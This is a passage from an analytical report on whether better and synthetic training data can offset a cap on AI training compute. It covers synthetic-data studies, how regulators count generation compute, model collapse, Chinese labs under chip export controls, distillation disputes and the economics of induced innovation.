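- SYNTH, a synthetic dataset that its makers built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, has the highest claimed multiplier, at 10 to 50. Niklaus and colleagues trained the same model on SYNTH and on DCLM, and SYNTH scored only 10.0. Their 12 benchmarks may suit it badly, since its makers concentrated on reasoning, but the result is hard to square with a tenfold gain in general efficiency.

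A multiplier of 6 to 9 is therefore plausible mainly for a developer who starts with poorly curated text.

### Controlled studies of synthetic text

Kang and colleagues compared rewritten web pages with textbooks that a model wrote from scratch. They trained models of up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on synthetic text did no better than those trained on ordinary web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The web text was unfiltered, so filtering alone would probably provide part of this gain.

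Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixtures work best, but at a much higher synthetic share, with scores peaking when 60% to 80% of the tokens were synthetic. One likely reason for the difference is that Kang and colleagues measured loss on human-written text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions. Rewriting pages as tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials worked better than plain paraphrasing. Text rewritten as tables with questions raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered it on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations on which the Phi approach also helped little. Some of the benefit may come from practising the format of the tests.

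Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, studied what happens when a developer runs out of text. They gave models about a tenth of the tokens recommended under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. They then used a generator with about a billion parameters to rewrite this text, training it with reinforcement learning to stay faithful to the source and to produce passages the student model could still learn from. The table compares their results with the others.

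| Study | Models trained | Synthetic share | Compared with | Reported gain | Generator size where gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.1B to 3B parameters, up to 200B tokens | About 30% was best | Unfiltered web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster | 8B |
| *BeyondWeb* | 1B to 8B parameters, 180B to 1T tokens | 40% | Lightly curated web text | Same score 7.7 times faster | 3B |
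| *BeyondWeb* | 8B parameters, 180B tokens | 40% | Nemotron-Synth | Same score 2.7 times faster | 3B |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 0.5B to 6.2B parameters, 21B tokens | 60% to 80% was best | Filtered web text | Score of 17.2 against 13.8 | 1B |
| Yu and Xiong | 0.4B to 2B parameters, up to 70B tokens | Not given | Repeating the same text | Worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as many unique tokens | Not given |

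Yu and Xiong's rewriting method mainly increases the supply of training text. Their 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 56.8 billion tokens, counting repeats, and did about as well as it would have on 57.4 billion tokens of fresh web text. The rewriting therefore replaced the missing text almost one for one but saved no training compute. The data pipeline used 19% of the total compute, so the whole process took about a quarter more compute than training on fresh text would have. The method would help a developer who had run short of good text under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it would add little under a cap of 10^24, where filtered web text is plentiful.

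*BeyondWeb* offers evidence that rewriting can also make each token more useful. In one experiment, a model with a billion parameters averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks after training twice on ten billion tokens of web text, and 46.2% after training once on twenty billion unique tokens. When DatologyAI's rewritten text made up half of the data, the model averaged 50.4%. The model that rewrote the text had been trained on far more than twenty billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge that wasn't in the original text.

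All these comparisons hold the student's training tokens fixed or count only the compute used to train it, so they understate the compute that synthetic text required. In Niklaus and colleagues' least compute-intensive setup, generating the text took eight GPU-days, while training the student would take about three and a half on an H100 running at half its peak speed. The most compute-intensive setup took over 15 GPU-months and produced no better results.

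Rewriting adds proportionally much less compute when the student model is large. For a student with 91 billion parameters, a 1.7-billion-parameter generator would add under 1% to the total compute, or perhaps 10% to the chip time. If the finding that small generators are good enough holds at that scale, developers under a strict cap would have enough compute to rewrite all their text. The evidence covers students only up to 6.2 billion parameters, and at that size a 12-billion-parameter generator was slightly better than a 1-billion-parameter one.

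### What counts toward the cap

Whether generating synthetic data uses up a developer's compute allowance depends on how regulators count compute. Former President Biden's executive order on AI left out synthetic data generation, according to Epoch AI, while the EU's AI Act includes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it toward 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which a model is subject to extra duties. A developer who trains on private synthetic data should include all the compute used to generate it, even for samples that were discarded.

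The Commission exempts the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. It also exempts failed data-generation experiments and the training of the parent model in distillation, which often takes the most compute. A developer could therefore use FinePhrase without counting any of the compute behind it. It could also publish its own synthetic data to get the same exemption, though competitors could then use the data too.

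A model's legality can depend on whether the compute used to generate its synthetic data is counted. Phi-4's pretraining alone is below the strictest proposed ceiling, but adding the 25% that Epoch AI estimates for generation brings the total to about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, just above it. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, which is more than generation adds.

A compute cap that doesn't count synthetic data generation encourages developers to do more of it. Suppose a developer with an allowance of 10^24 FLOP wants a trillion tokens from a 400-billion-parameter teacher. If generation counts, it takes 80% of the allowance, and the new text has to make training five times as efficient to make up for the compute used. With a 37-billion-parameter teacher, the text has to make training only 8% more efficient. If generation doesn't count, any improvement justifies using the larger teacher,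 and the developer can generate ten drafts of each text and keep the best.

Counting the compute used to generate data would do little to discourage rewriting with small models, which takes little compute. It would mainly affect text from large teacher models, such as long worked solutions to hard problems. Developers can also move compute outside the count most easily for this kind of data. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts during the training run, so the compute for them would normally count toward the run's total. A developer could instead generate and check the attempts beforehand, then train only on the successful ones.

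*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to updating a deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions. It names synthetic data as one reason pretraining compute now predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to.

### Collapse and narrowing

Model collapse is a decline in quality when models are trained on text generated by earlier models. Rare material disappears first. A phrase that appears in one document in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million documents. If the next model is trained only on a sample that lacks the phrase, it can't learn the phrase or pass it on to later models. Over several generations of models, the text becomes more uniform as more of the unusual material is lost.

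Kang and colleagues recount that research in 2024 predicted harm from even one round of training on synthetic text. In one experiment, making 1% of the data synthetic was enough to cause collapse. But that experiment trained a 124-million-parameter model on simple stories, and much of the theory concerned regression models, which are far simpler than language models.

Later work suggests that developers can avoid collapse by keeping real text in the mixture. Kang and colleagues saw no decline from rewritten text in a single round of training, although mixtures with textbooks generated from scratch showed some of the predicted pattern. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3, while one also trained on ordinary web text scored 14.3. Yu and Xiong generated text in several rounds and found that keeping the text from earlier rounds closed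 79% of the gap between repeating a small dataset and having enough fresh text, compared with 57% when they discarded it at each round.

None of these studies followed a long chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Under a permanent cap, developers might build such a chain, since they would train model after model at the same scale. They would still have today's human text, which is the main protection.

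Loss of variety is a more immediate problem. In a small example from the essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Anthropic's Claude wrote about the Lighthouse of Alexandria three times out of four when asked for stories about a historic event. Niklaus and colleagues found the same tendency in rewritten text. Of 10,000 mathematics problems from a small Qwen3 model, 7,619 began with the same word. Another small model, SmolLM2, followed instructions less reliably and completed only 68% of its solutions in a sample of 1,000, but models trained on its more varied text performed better.

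The usual remedy is to give the generator a different source document each time, but its output can still depart from the source. When Yu and Xiong asked their untrained generator to turn passages into questions and answers, only 35% of the results were faithful to the original. Reinforcement learning raised this to 96%, but the rewritten text was still somewhat more predictable than the human text it came from.

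### When the teacher stops improving

When a model rewrites existing text to produce training data, using a better model hardly helps, because the source text supplies the facts. Kang and colleagues even found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was sometimes worse than text from an 8-billion-parameter one. But when a model writes explanations or solutions without a source text, its mistakes and gaps in knowledge limit what another model can learn from them.

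Large developers can currently raise this limit by training a bigger teacher model. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes labs that train large models to write data for smaller ones, and never release the large models because serving them would cost too much. A cap on training compute would apply to new teachers as well as their students.

On tasks that a program can check, such as coding or formal proofs, a student model can outperform its teacher by training only on successful attempts. But if the teacher succeeds 5% of the time, each correct solution takes about 20 attempts. In much of science, checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment, so computing power alone can't supply verified examples.

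## What did labs under chip export controls do with their effort?

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls are the closest thing to a trial of a compute cap, and they have kept capable developers short of compute for four years. Three of these developers publish technical reports on their models: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (which makes GLM).

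### How tight was the limit?

The American government tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The 2023 rules stopped sales of the H800 too, but companies kept the ones they had already bought, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

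The shortage was large. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, put together. OpenAI spent even more. But Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting advanced chips in overseas data centres or buying smuggled ones. They also used chips they had stockpiled.

The table estimates training compute for six models with C = 6ND.

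| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40B | 28.5T | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13B | 32T | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16B | 45T | 4.3 × 10^24 |

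All of these runs exceed the strictest proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and the compute used in DeepSeek's largest run roughly tripled in 16 months. Chinese labs kept scaling up under the controls, but the controls left them well behind their competitors in compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, used ten times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, which came close to o1 on some tests.

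### DeepSeek

DeepSeek designed V3's training around the H800's slow chip-to-chip connections. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters used to process a token are often on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek scheduled most of this traffic to happen while the chips were calculating. It also did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers and reported that, in trials, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

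For R1, released less than a month after V3, DeepSeek kept the architecture and added reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. In an early version that used no worked examples, this raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem instead of using a second large model to judge them, which saves compute and memory. The method needs a supply of problems whose solutions can be checked, but the novelty was in how the model learned from them.

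Most of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is about reducing the computation and memory needed for long inputs. An ordinary Transformer compares each new token with every earlier one and keeps a record of each earlier token in its key-value cache. With a million tokens of input, the comparisons require a lot of computation and the cache takes up a lot of memory. Some layers of V4-Pro therefore merge every four tokens into one record and use only the 1,024 most relevant of the roughly 250,000 records for each new token. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and use all of the roughly 7,800 resulting records. For an input of this length, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as the previous model, V3.2, and a tenth of the cache.

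DeepSeek also switched to an optimiser called Muon, which trains models faster. Its software for the mixture-of-experts layers ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives when serving users, and DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese alternative. In post-training, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single model.

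*DeepSeek-V4* has about nine pages on architecture, nine on infrastructure and less than one on pretraining data. DeepSeek removed automatically generated and templated web pages, partly to guard against model collapse. It also prioritized long documents such as scientific papers, and added data on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with software tools. The pretraining data section gives no figure for how much any of these changes helped.

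The smaller V4-Flash shows the combined effect of these changes. Its base model (the model before post-training) scored higher than V3.2's on 17 of 24 tests, with about a third as many active parameters and roughly three-quarters of the training compute used for V3. It did worse on MATH and on one of the two programming tests. DeepSeek credits the gain to architecture, data and training methods, but does not say how much each contributed.

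Data plays a larger part in DeepSeek's post-training. For V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 complex instructions to train the model as an agent. For V4.1-Flash, the company built automated systems to generate more tasks, construct environments for them and give the model more practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) states that post-training used no new algorithm and that "All substantive changes lie instead in the data pipeline." This is the clearest example in these reports of a lab short of compute putting its effort into data.

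The same model also has a substantially new architecture. Most of a prompt passes through only half of the layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to process it. Layers share parts of the cache and store them as 4-bit numbers, so the cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. The model can also look up common word sequences in a table of 196 billion parameters instead of computing all of the information about them.

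V4.1-Flash's base model performed about as well as V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the estimates in the table, it took 44% as much training compute, a compute multiplier of about 2.2 in less than five months. DeepSeek attributes this to both more efficient use of parameters and better training data. Even if data accounted for the whole improvement, a factor of 2.2 would be much smaller than the tenfold gap in spending.

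### Moonshot and Zhipu

For Kimi K2, Moonshot had a model rewrite factual passages in different styles and from different perspectives, then checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning. In one trial, a model trained on the original text ten times scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while a model trained once on each of ten rewrites scored 28.9%. The gain took almost no extra training compute, though the rewriting itself used some. For the final training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

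Moonshot also generated data for agentic work. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools and used models to create over 20,000 more. Other models then simulated users and the tools' responses, and Moonshot kept only the attempts that a judging model rated as successful.

Some of K2's efficiency came from its architecture and optimiser. The model uses about 3% of its trillion parameters on each token. Moonshot estimated that reaching the same loss took 1.69 times less compute with 8 of K2's 384 experts active than with one in eight active. Moonshot also modified the Muon optimiser to make large runs more stable, and trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. In earlier experiments, it had found that Muon needed about half as much compute as the standard optimiser, a larger saving than from activating fewer experts.

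Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places K3 very close to the frontier at its release. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, it came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Unlike DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot didn't price K3 as a cheap substitute for American models. The increase in size suggests that a good part of the improvement came from scaling up, which leaks in the export controls made easier.

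Zhipu also scaled up. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with about twice the parameters of GLM-4.5, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's method of processing each token using only a selection of earlier ones, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. For reinforcement learning, it separated generating attempts from training on them, so that chips sit idle less. Zhipu's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists the new features of GLM-5.2 as a million-token context, a choice of how long the model reasons, and an improved architecture.

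### Where the documented changes lie

The table lists the main changes by type, with their reported gains. A dash means that no change described here fits the category.

| Model | Architecture | Chip-level efficiency | Training method | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B of 671B parameters active | 8-bit training; communication during computation | – | 14.8T tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Same as V3 | – | RL on scored problems: AIME from 15.6% to 71.0% | Checkable problems |
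| DeepSeek-V4 | V4-Pro at a million tokens: 27% of the operations, 10% of the cache | Expert layers run 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast | Muon; over ten specialist teachers | 32T to 33T tokens; stricter filters; long documents |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Nearly half the computation for prompts | 4-bit cache | – | 45T tokens; generated agent tasks |
| Kimi K2 | About 3% of parameters active: 1.69 times less compute | – | More stable Muon: no loss spikes | Rewritten text: SimpleQA from 23.8% to 28.9%; over 20,000 invented tools |
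| GLM-5 | DeepSeek's sparse attention | Less waiting during RL | – | 28.5T tokens |

Most of the documented innovations from labs under export controls are in model architecture and efficient use of chips. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese research more broadly. After the 2022 controls, it put relatively more emphasis on efficient fine-tuning, faster inference, model compression and running AI on small devices. None of these is mainly a way to improve training data. The controls may not have caused the shift, since demand for cheaper AI grew everywhere over the same years.

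However, technical reports probably understate the work on data. All three companies release their model weights, which nobody could run without knowing the architecture, but they can keep the training data and the programs that produced it secret. Gains from architecture are also easier to quantify, because an engineer can count operations and bytes, whereas measuring the effect of a dataset takes training runs. The page counts in *DeepSeek-V4* are therefore a poor guide to how its researchers spent their time.

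Much of the architectural work also helps with running models more than with training them. Compressing the cache reduces the cost of answering users and running agents for long periods, but does much less to reduce the compute needed for pretraining on short documents. This makes sense for companies that need their chips to serve customers as well as train models. If only training runs were capped, these companies would have less reason to work on cache compression and could spend more of their effort on data.

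The focus of the reports also changes over time. DeepSeek's V3 stands out for low-level engineering and R1 for its training method, while in V4.1-Flash the progress in post-training came from data. This shift may have little to do with chips, because once reinforcement learning works, a developer needs many more training tasks whatever its compute budget.

### Can a compute-poor lab innovate, copy or distil its way to the frontier?

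Epoch AI examined whether labs with less compute can make up a tenfold difference. An improvement narrows the gap only if it helps those labs more than it helps the labs with more compute. If both groups adopt a dataset that doubles efficiency, the gap in effective compute is still tenfold.

Scarcity may encourage compute-poor labs to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute, especially since they lose less when a run fails. But labs with more compute can run more experiments, and they benefit more from improvements that become more valuable at scale. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies with plenty of compute developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks compute-poor labs will probably find new methods slowly.

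Copying the leaders' methods helps labs under export controls catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months and with little public information. But a lab that learns of a new method still has to test it and then train a model for perhaps three months, during which the leaders move ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research.

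The Chinese labs also copy one another. DeepSeek's version of the Muon optimizer builds on Moonshot's, and Zhipu uses DeepSeek's attention mechanism. This lets several companies short of compute share the work of research, but American developers can read the labs' reports too.

Distillation is more promising. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on material from R1, about 800,000 examples with some four billion tokens in total. Epoch AI compared the results:

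| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37B | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student uses almost as many parameters per token as R1, so it saves little pretraining compute. The 7B student uses less than a fifth as many as R1 and kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, but only 69% of its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. According to Epoch AI, distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. The difference between the two tests is a reason to doubt that the MATH figure reflects an equally large gain in general ability.

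Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several across a broad range of tasks, but does not close it. If it shrank the gap by a factor of four, for example, a 2.5-fold gap would remain. Distilled models may also be fitted more narrowly to benchmarks, and a lab still needs its own environments and large-scale reinforcement learning to produce strong reasoning. The leading companies can also make distillation less effective by keeping their best models private.

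### The dispute over distillation

American companies object when competitors train on their models' outputs without permission, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining data. It acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by those models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly.

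Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates from the alleged number of exchanges that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 experiment used. That would be enough to improve post-training meaningfully, but it is a very small amount compared with a pretraining corpus of 15 to 45 trillion tokens.

Independent evidence is weak. Comparisons of the words and phrases that models overuse suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on outputs of OpenAI's models to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, partly because people have also suggested that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek.

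If the accusations are right, some of what looks like good data replacing compute was access to American companies' compute, just as the Phi models benefited from the compute behind their teachers. How much is unknown, but the labs don't depend on foreign models for everything, since DeepSeek used its own specialist models as teachers for V4.

### The tightening of November 2026

Overseas computing power and distillation both became harder for Chinese developers to use in the autumn of 2026. A US rule that took effect on November 19 uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic were also getting better at preventing distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two changes as a simultaneous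 clampdown on methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, the roughly three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November, but the model has been delayed, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The source said Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

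Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter say it expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the interval depended only on computing power, doubling it would imply that about half of Moonshot's computing power was abroad. The sources didn't give that figure, and other bottlenecks could account for part of the expected slowdown.

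Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released on November 23, relied on a new architecture. In the model, 28 of the layers run twice on each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Zhipu continued training the existing GLM-5 base, which has about 750 billion parameters, instead of starting a new one (Faisal, 2026, *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision*). The company says the design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters, but it had published figures only for a 30-billion-parameter model, not for the full model, according to a Korean article on the release (Song, 2026).

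Running layers twice increases the number of operations per token but saves the memory that extra layers would take up. Zhipu saved training compute mainly by reusing the old base. Companies that aren't short of chips also use the design. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, points out that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, had released a model with repeated layers three days earlier.

The delays are evidence that better data cannot quickly replace lost compute. Moonshot had been rewriting text and generating agent tasks since at least 2025, yet it still expects to take twice as long without its overseas chips. If more work on data could make up the loss, the schedule would hardly change. The shortage would slow its work on data as well as its training runs.

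The delay to GLM-5.5 is harder to interpret because its first reported cause was a shortage of data from stronger models. The delay suggests that this data was valuable and that Zhipu couldn't produce an equally good replacement in time. A lab might find a replacement given a few years, and release dates don't show how good the eventual models will be. The evidence so far covers only a few weeks under the new rule and comes mostly from anonymous sources describing what they expect to happen.

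## Have money and researchers moved toward data, and did scarce compute cause it?

Even if better data can't make up for lost chips, a shortage of compute could still change what people work on. Economists call this induced innovation. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2009) quotes the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk used the same idea to explain why American industry progressed faster than British industry in the nineteenth century. He argued that scarce labour gave American manufacturers more reason to buy machines.

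A binding cap on compute acts like a price increase even if chips get cheaper, because a developer at the limit can't buy more at any price. Hicks's theory therefore predicts more work on saving compute, and better data is only one way to do that.

### When does scarcity redirect research?

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, describes two forces that pull research in opposite directions. The price effect favours scarce inputs, because what they produce is expensive. The market-size effect favours abundant inputs, because an improvement is worth more when it can be applied to more of the input. Their strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

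A standard formula for output from two inputs shows why this matters for a cap:

Y = [(aK)^r + (bD)^r]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ

K is compute, D is data, a is how efficiently the developer uses compute, and b is the quality of the data. A 1% improvement in b raises output (bD/aK)^r times as much as a 1% improvement in a. A cap that cuts K tenfold raises this ratio about threefold if σ is 2, which makes work on data more attractive. If σ is 0.5, the same cap lowers the ratio tenfold, and the developer should concentrate on using compute more efficiently.

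The scaling law with a data-quality multiplier falls between these cases. Because q multiplies C, doubling either one has the same effect at any budget, so σ is 1 and a cap on compute would leave their relative returns unchanged. The reasons to expect a shift toward data come from departures from this law, such as the tendency of filtering to help most at small budgets. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, argue that economists should treat data as a separate input. They see signs that data and compute are partly complements and partly substitutes, but say the elasticities have not been determined empirically.

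Acemoglu's 2009 paper separates the direction of research from its pace. Scarcity of an input speeds up progress if better technology makes an extra unit of that input less valuable, and slows progress if better technology makes the extra unit more valuable. In most standard growth models, better technology makes labour more valuable, so scarce labour slows progress. Habakkuk's argument that scarce labour encourages invention works best when the new technology is a machine that takes over a worker's task.

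Whether a compute cap gives AI developers more reason to work on data depends on what they value in a model. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a data improvement that doubles efficiency reduces loss about twice as much at a budget of 10^24 FLOP as at 10^26, so a developer who cares only about loss has more reason to work on data when compute is scarce. If a model's value instead rises in proportion to effective compute, the same improvement is worth a hundredth as much at the smaller budget. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same value, the improvement is worth the same at both budgets and the cap makes no difference. Theory alone therefore can't show that a cap would increase work on data.

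### Can researchers replace experiments?

A lab that loses chips could try to keep up its research by hiring more people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well this would work. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to compare each lab's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the price of compute. If labs choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, the elasticity of substitution between them is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when relative wages rise by 1%.

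Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that people and compute replace each other easily. But an experiment that was useful for understanding GPT-2 may be of little use for understanding a model a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second economic model, in which research needs both people and near-frontier experiments, and the number of these experiments is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The elasticity was then −0.10, effectively zero, meaning that adding people achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

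| Sample or method | People and compute | People and frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to reduce bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two columns imply very different effects from losing compute. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important, and a lab loses nine-tenths of its research compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, its research output falls to about 46% of the original level, and hiring two and a half times as many researchers would restore it. With an elasticity of zero, the same loss reduces output to 10%, and hiring more researchers doesn't raise it.

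Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right, and the data are poor. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of experiments constant in the frontier model, and they warn that that model's estimate could be badly wrong. The first model's estimate is also less secure than they suggest. They call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but the elasticity drops to 0.89 with different compute prices, which would make people and compute mild complements.

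The effect also depends on the type of cap. A ceiling on each training run doesn't reduce the compute available for research, so a lab could run more full-size experiments than before, which would help research in the frontier model. A lab under export controls is worse off if it wants to match rivals whose models keep growing, because each relevant experiment takes more of its limited compute.

The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments holds back progress, but leaves it out of its own model. Neither paper separates data work from other research. People could plausibly replace compute in data work, because an expert can write a solution that a teacher model would find only after many attempts. But people and compute look more like complements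 in choosing a data mixture, which requires ablations.

### What sanctions did to Chinese firms

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how Chinese firms responded to an earlier American restriction, a 2007 rule on exports to China of civilian products with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product codes, and officials dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, any difference that appeared after 2007 was an effect of the rule.

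Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and other foreign suppliers didn't fill the gap. The affected firms raised their R&D spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Private companies accounted for most of the response.

The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) gives the opposite result. It covers the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Cao and colleagues found 182 listed Chinese firms in a patent database and matched those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. After listing, patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it.

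A third study, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), measured what listing did to the firms' finances.

| | Liu and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Albertson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 59 types of product, from 2007 | Entity List | Entity List |
| Compared with | Importers of 18 dropped products | Unlisted firms with similar patents | Unlisted firms |
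| R&D spending | +49.1% | – | – |
| Patent applications | +41.3% | −9.9% | – |
| Sales or revenue | −3.4% | – | −58% |
| Employment | No significant change | – | −33% |

The restrictions differed in severity, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The 2007 rule cut off firms' access to certain products but left them otherwise able to trade, and their sales hardly fell. A firm on the Entity List loses easy access to almost all American technology. If it also loses more than half its revenue, it has much less money for research, however strong its reasons to innovate.

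Listing also cut firms off from foreign research partners. In the World Bank study, the whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents than before, as did the importers in Liu and colleagues' study. The most innovative tenth of firms in each industry also suffered less. Scarcity may therefore encourage research at firms with the skills to do it alone, but hurt it at firms that depended on foreign partners.

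Neither result is conclusive. When Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in R&D spending did not. Officials also chose which products to drop partly by their military use and their availability from other countries, so the comparison wasn't random. The difference between the two restrictions can't be the whole explanation, because Albertson and colleagues list four other papers in which firms on the Entity List became more innovative, spent relatively more on R&D or filed more patents.

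These studies don't measure work on AI training data, and patents would be a poor measure of it because labs mostly keep their data methods secret. Their evidence on the direction of research gives little support to a shift toward any one substitute. The importers' patents rose by 65.1% in fields related to the controlled products and by 41.6% in other fields. The most concentrated response came from Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, whose patents in those fields more than quadrupled, though the increase was only about 0.07 patents a year per firm. The equivalent in AI would be Chinese companies designing better chips, which is a way to end the compute shortage rather than adapt to it.

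### Who is paying for data?

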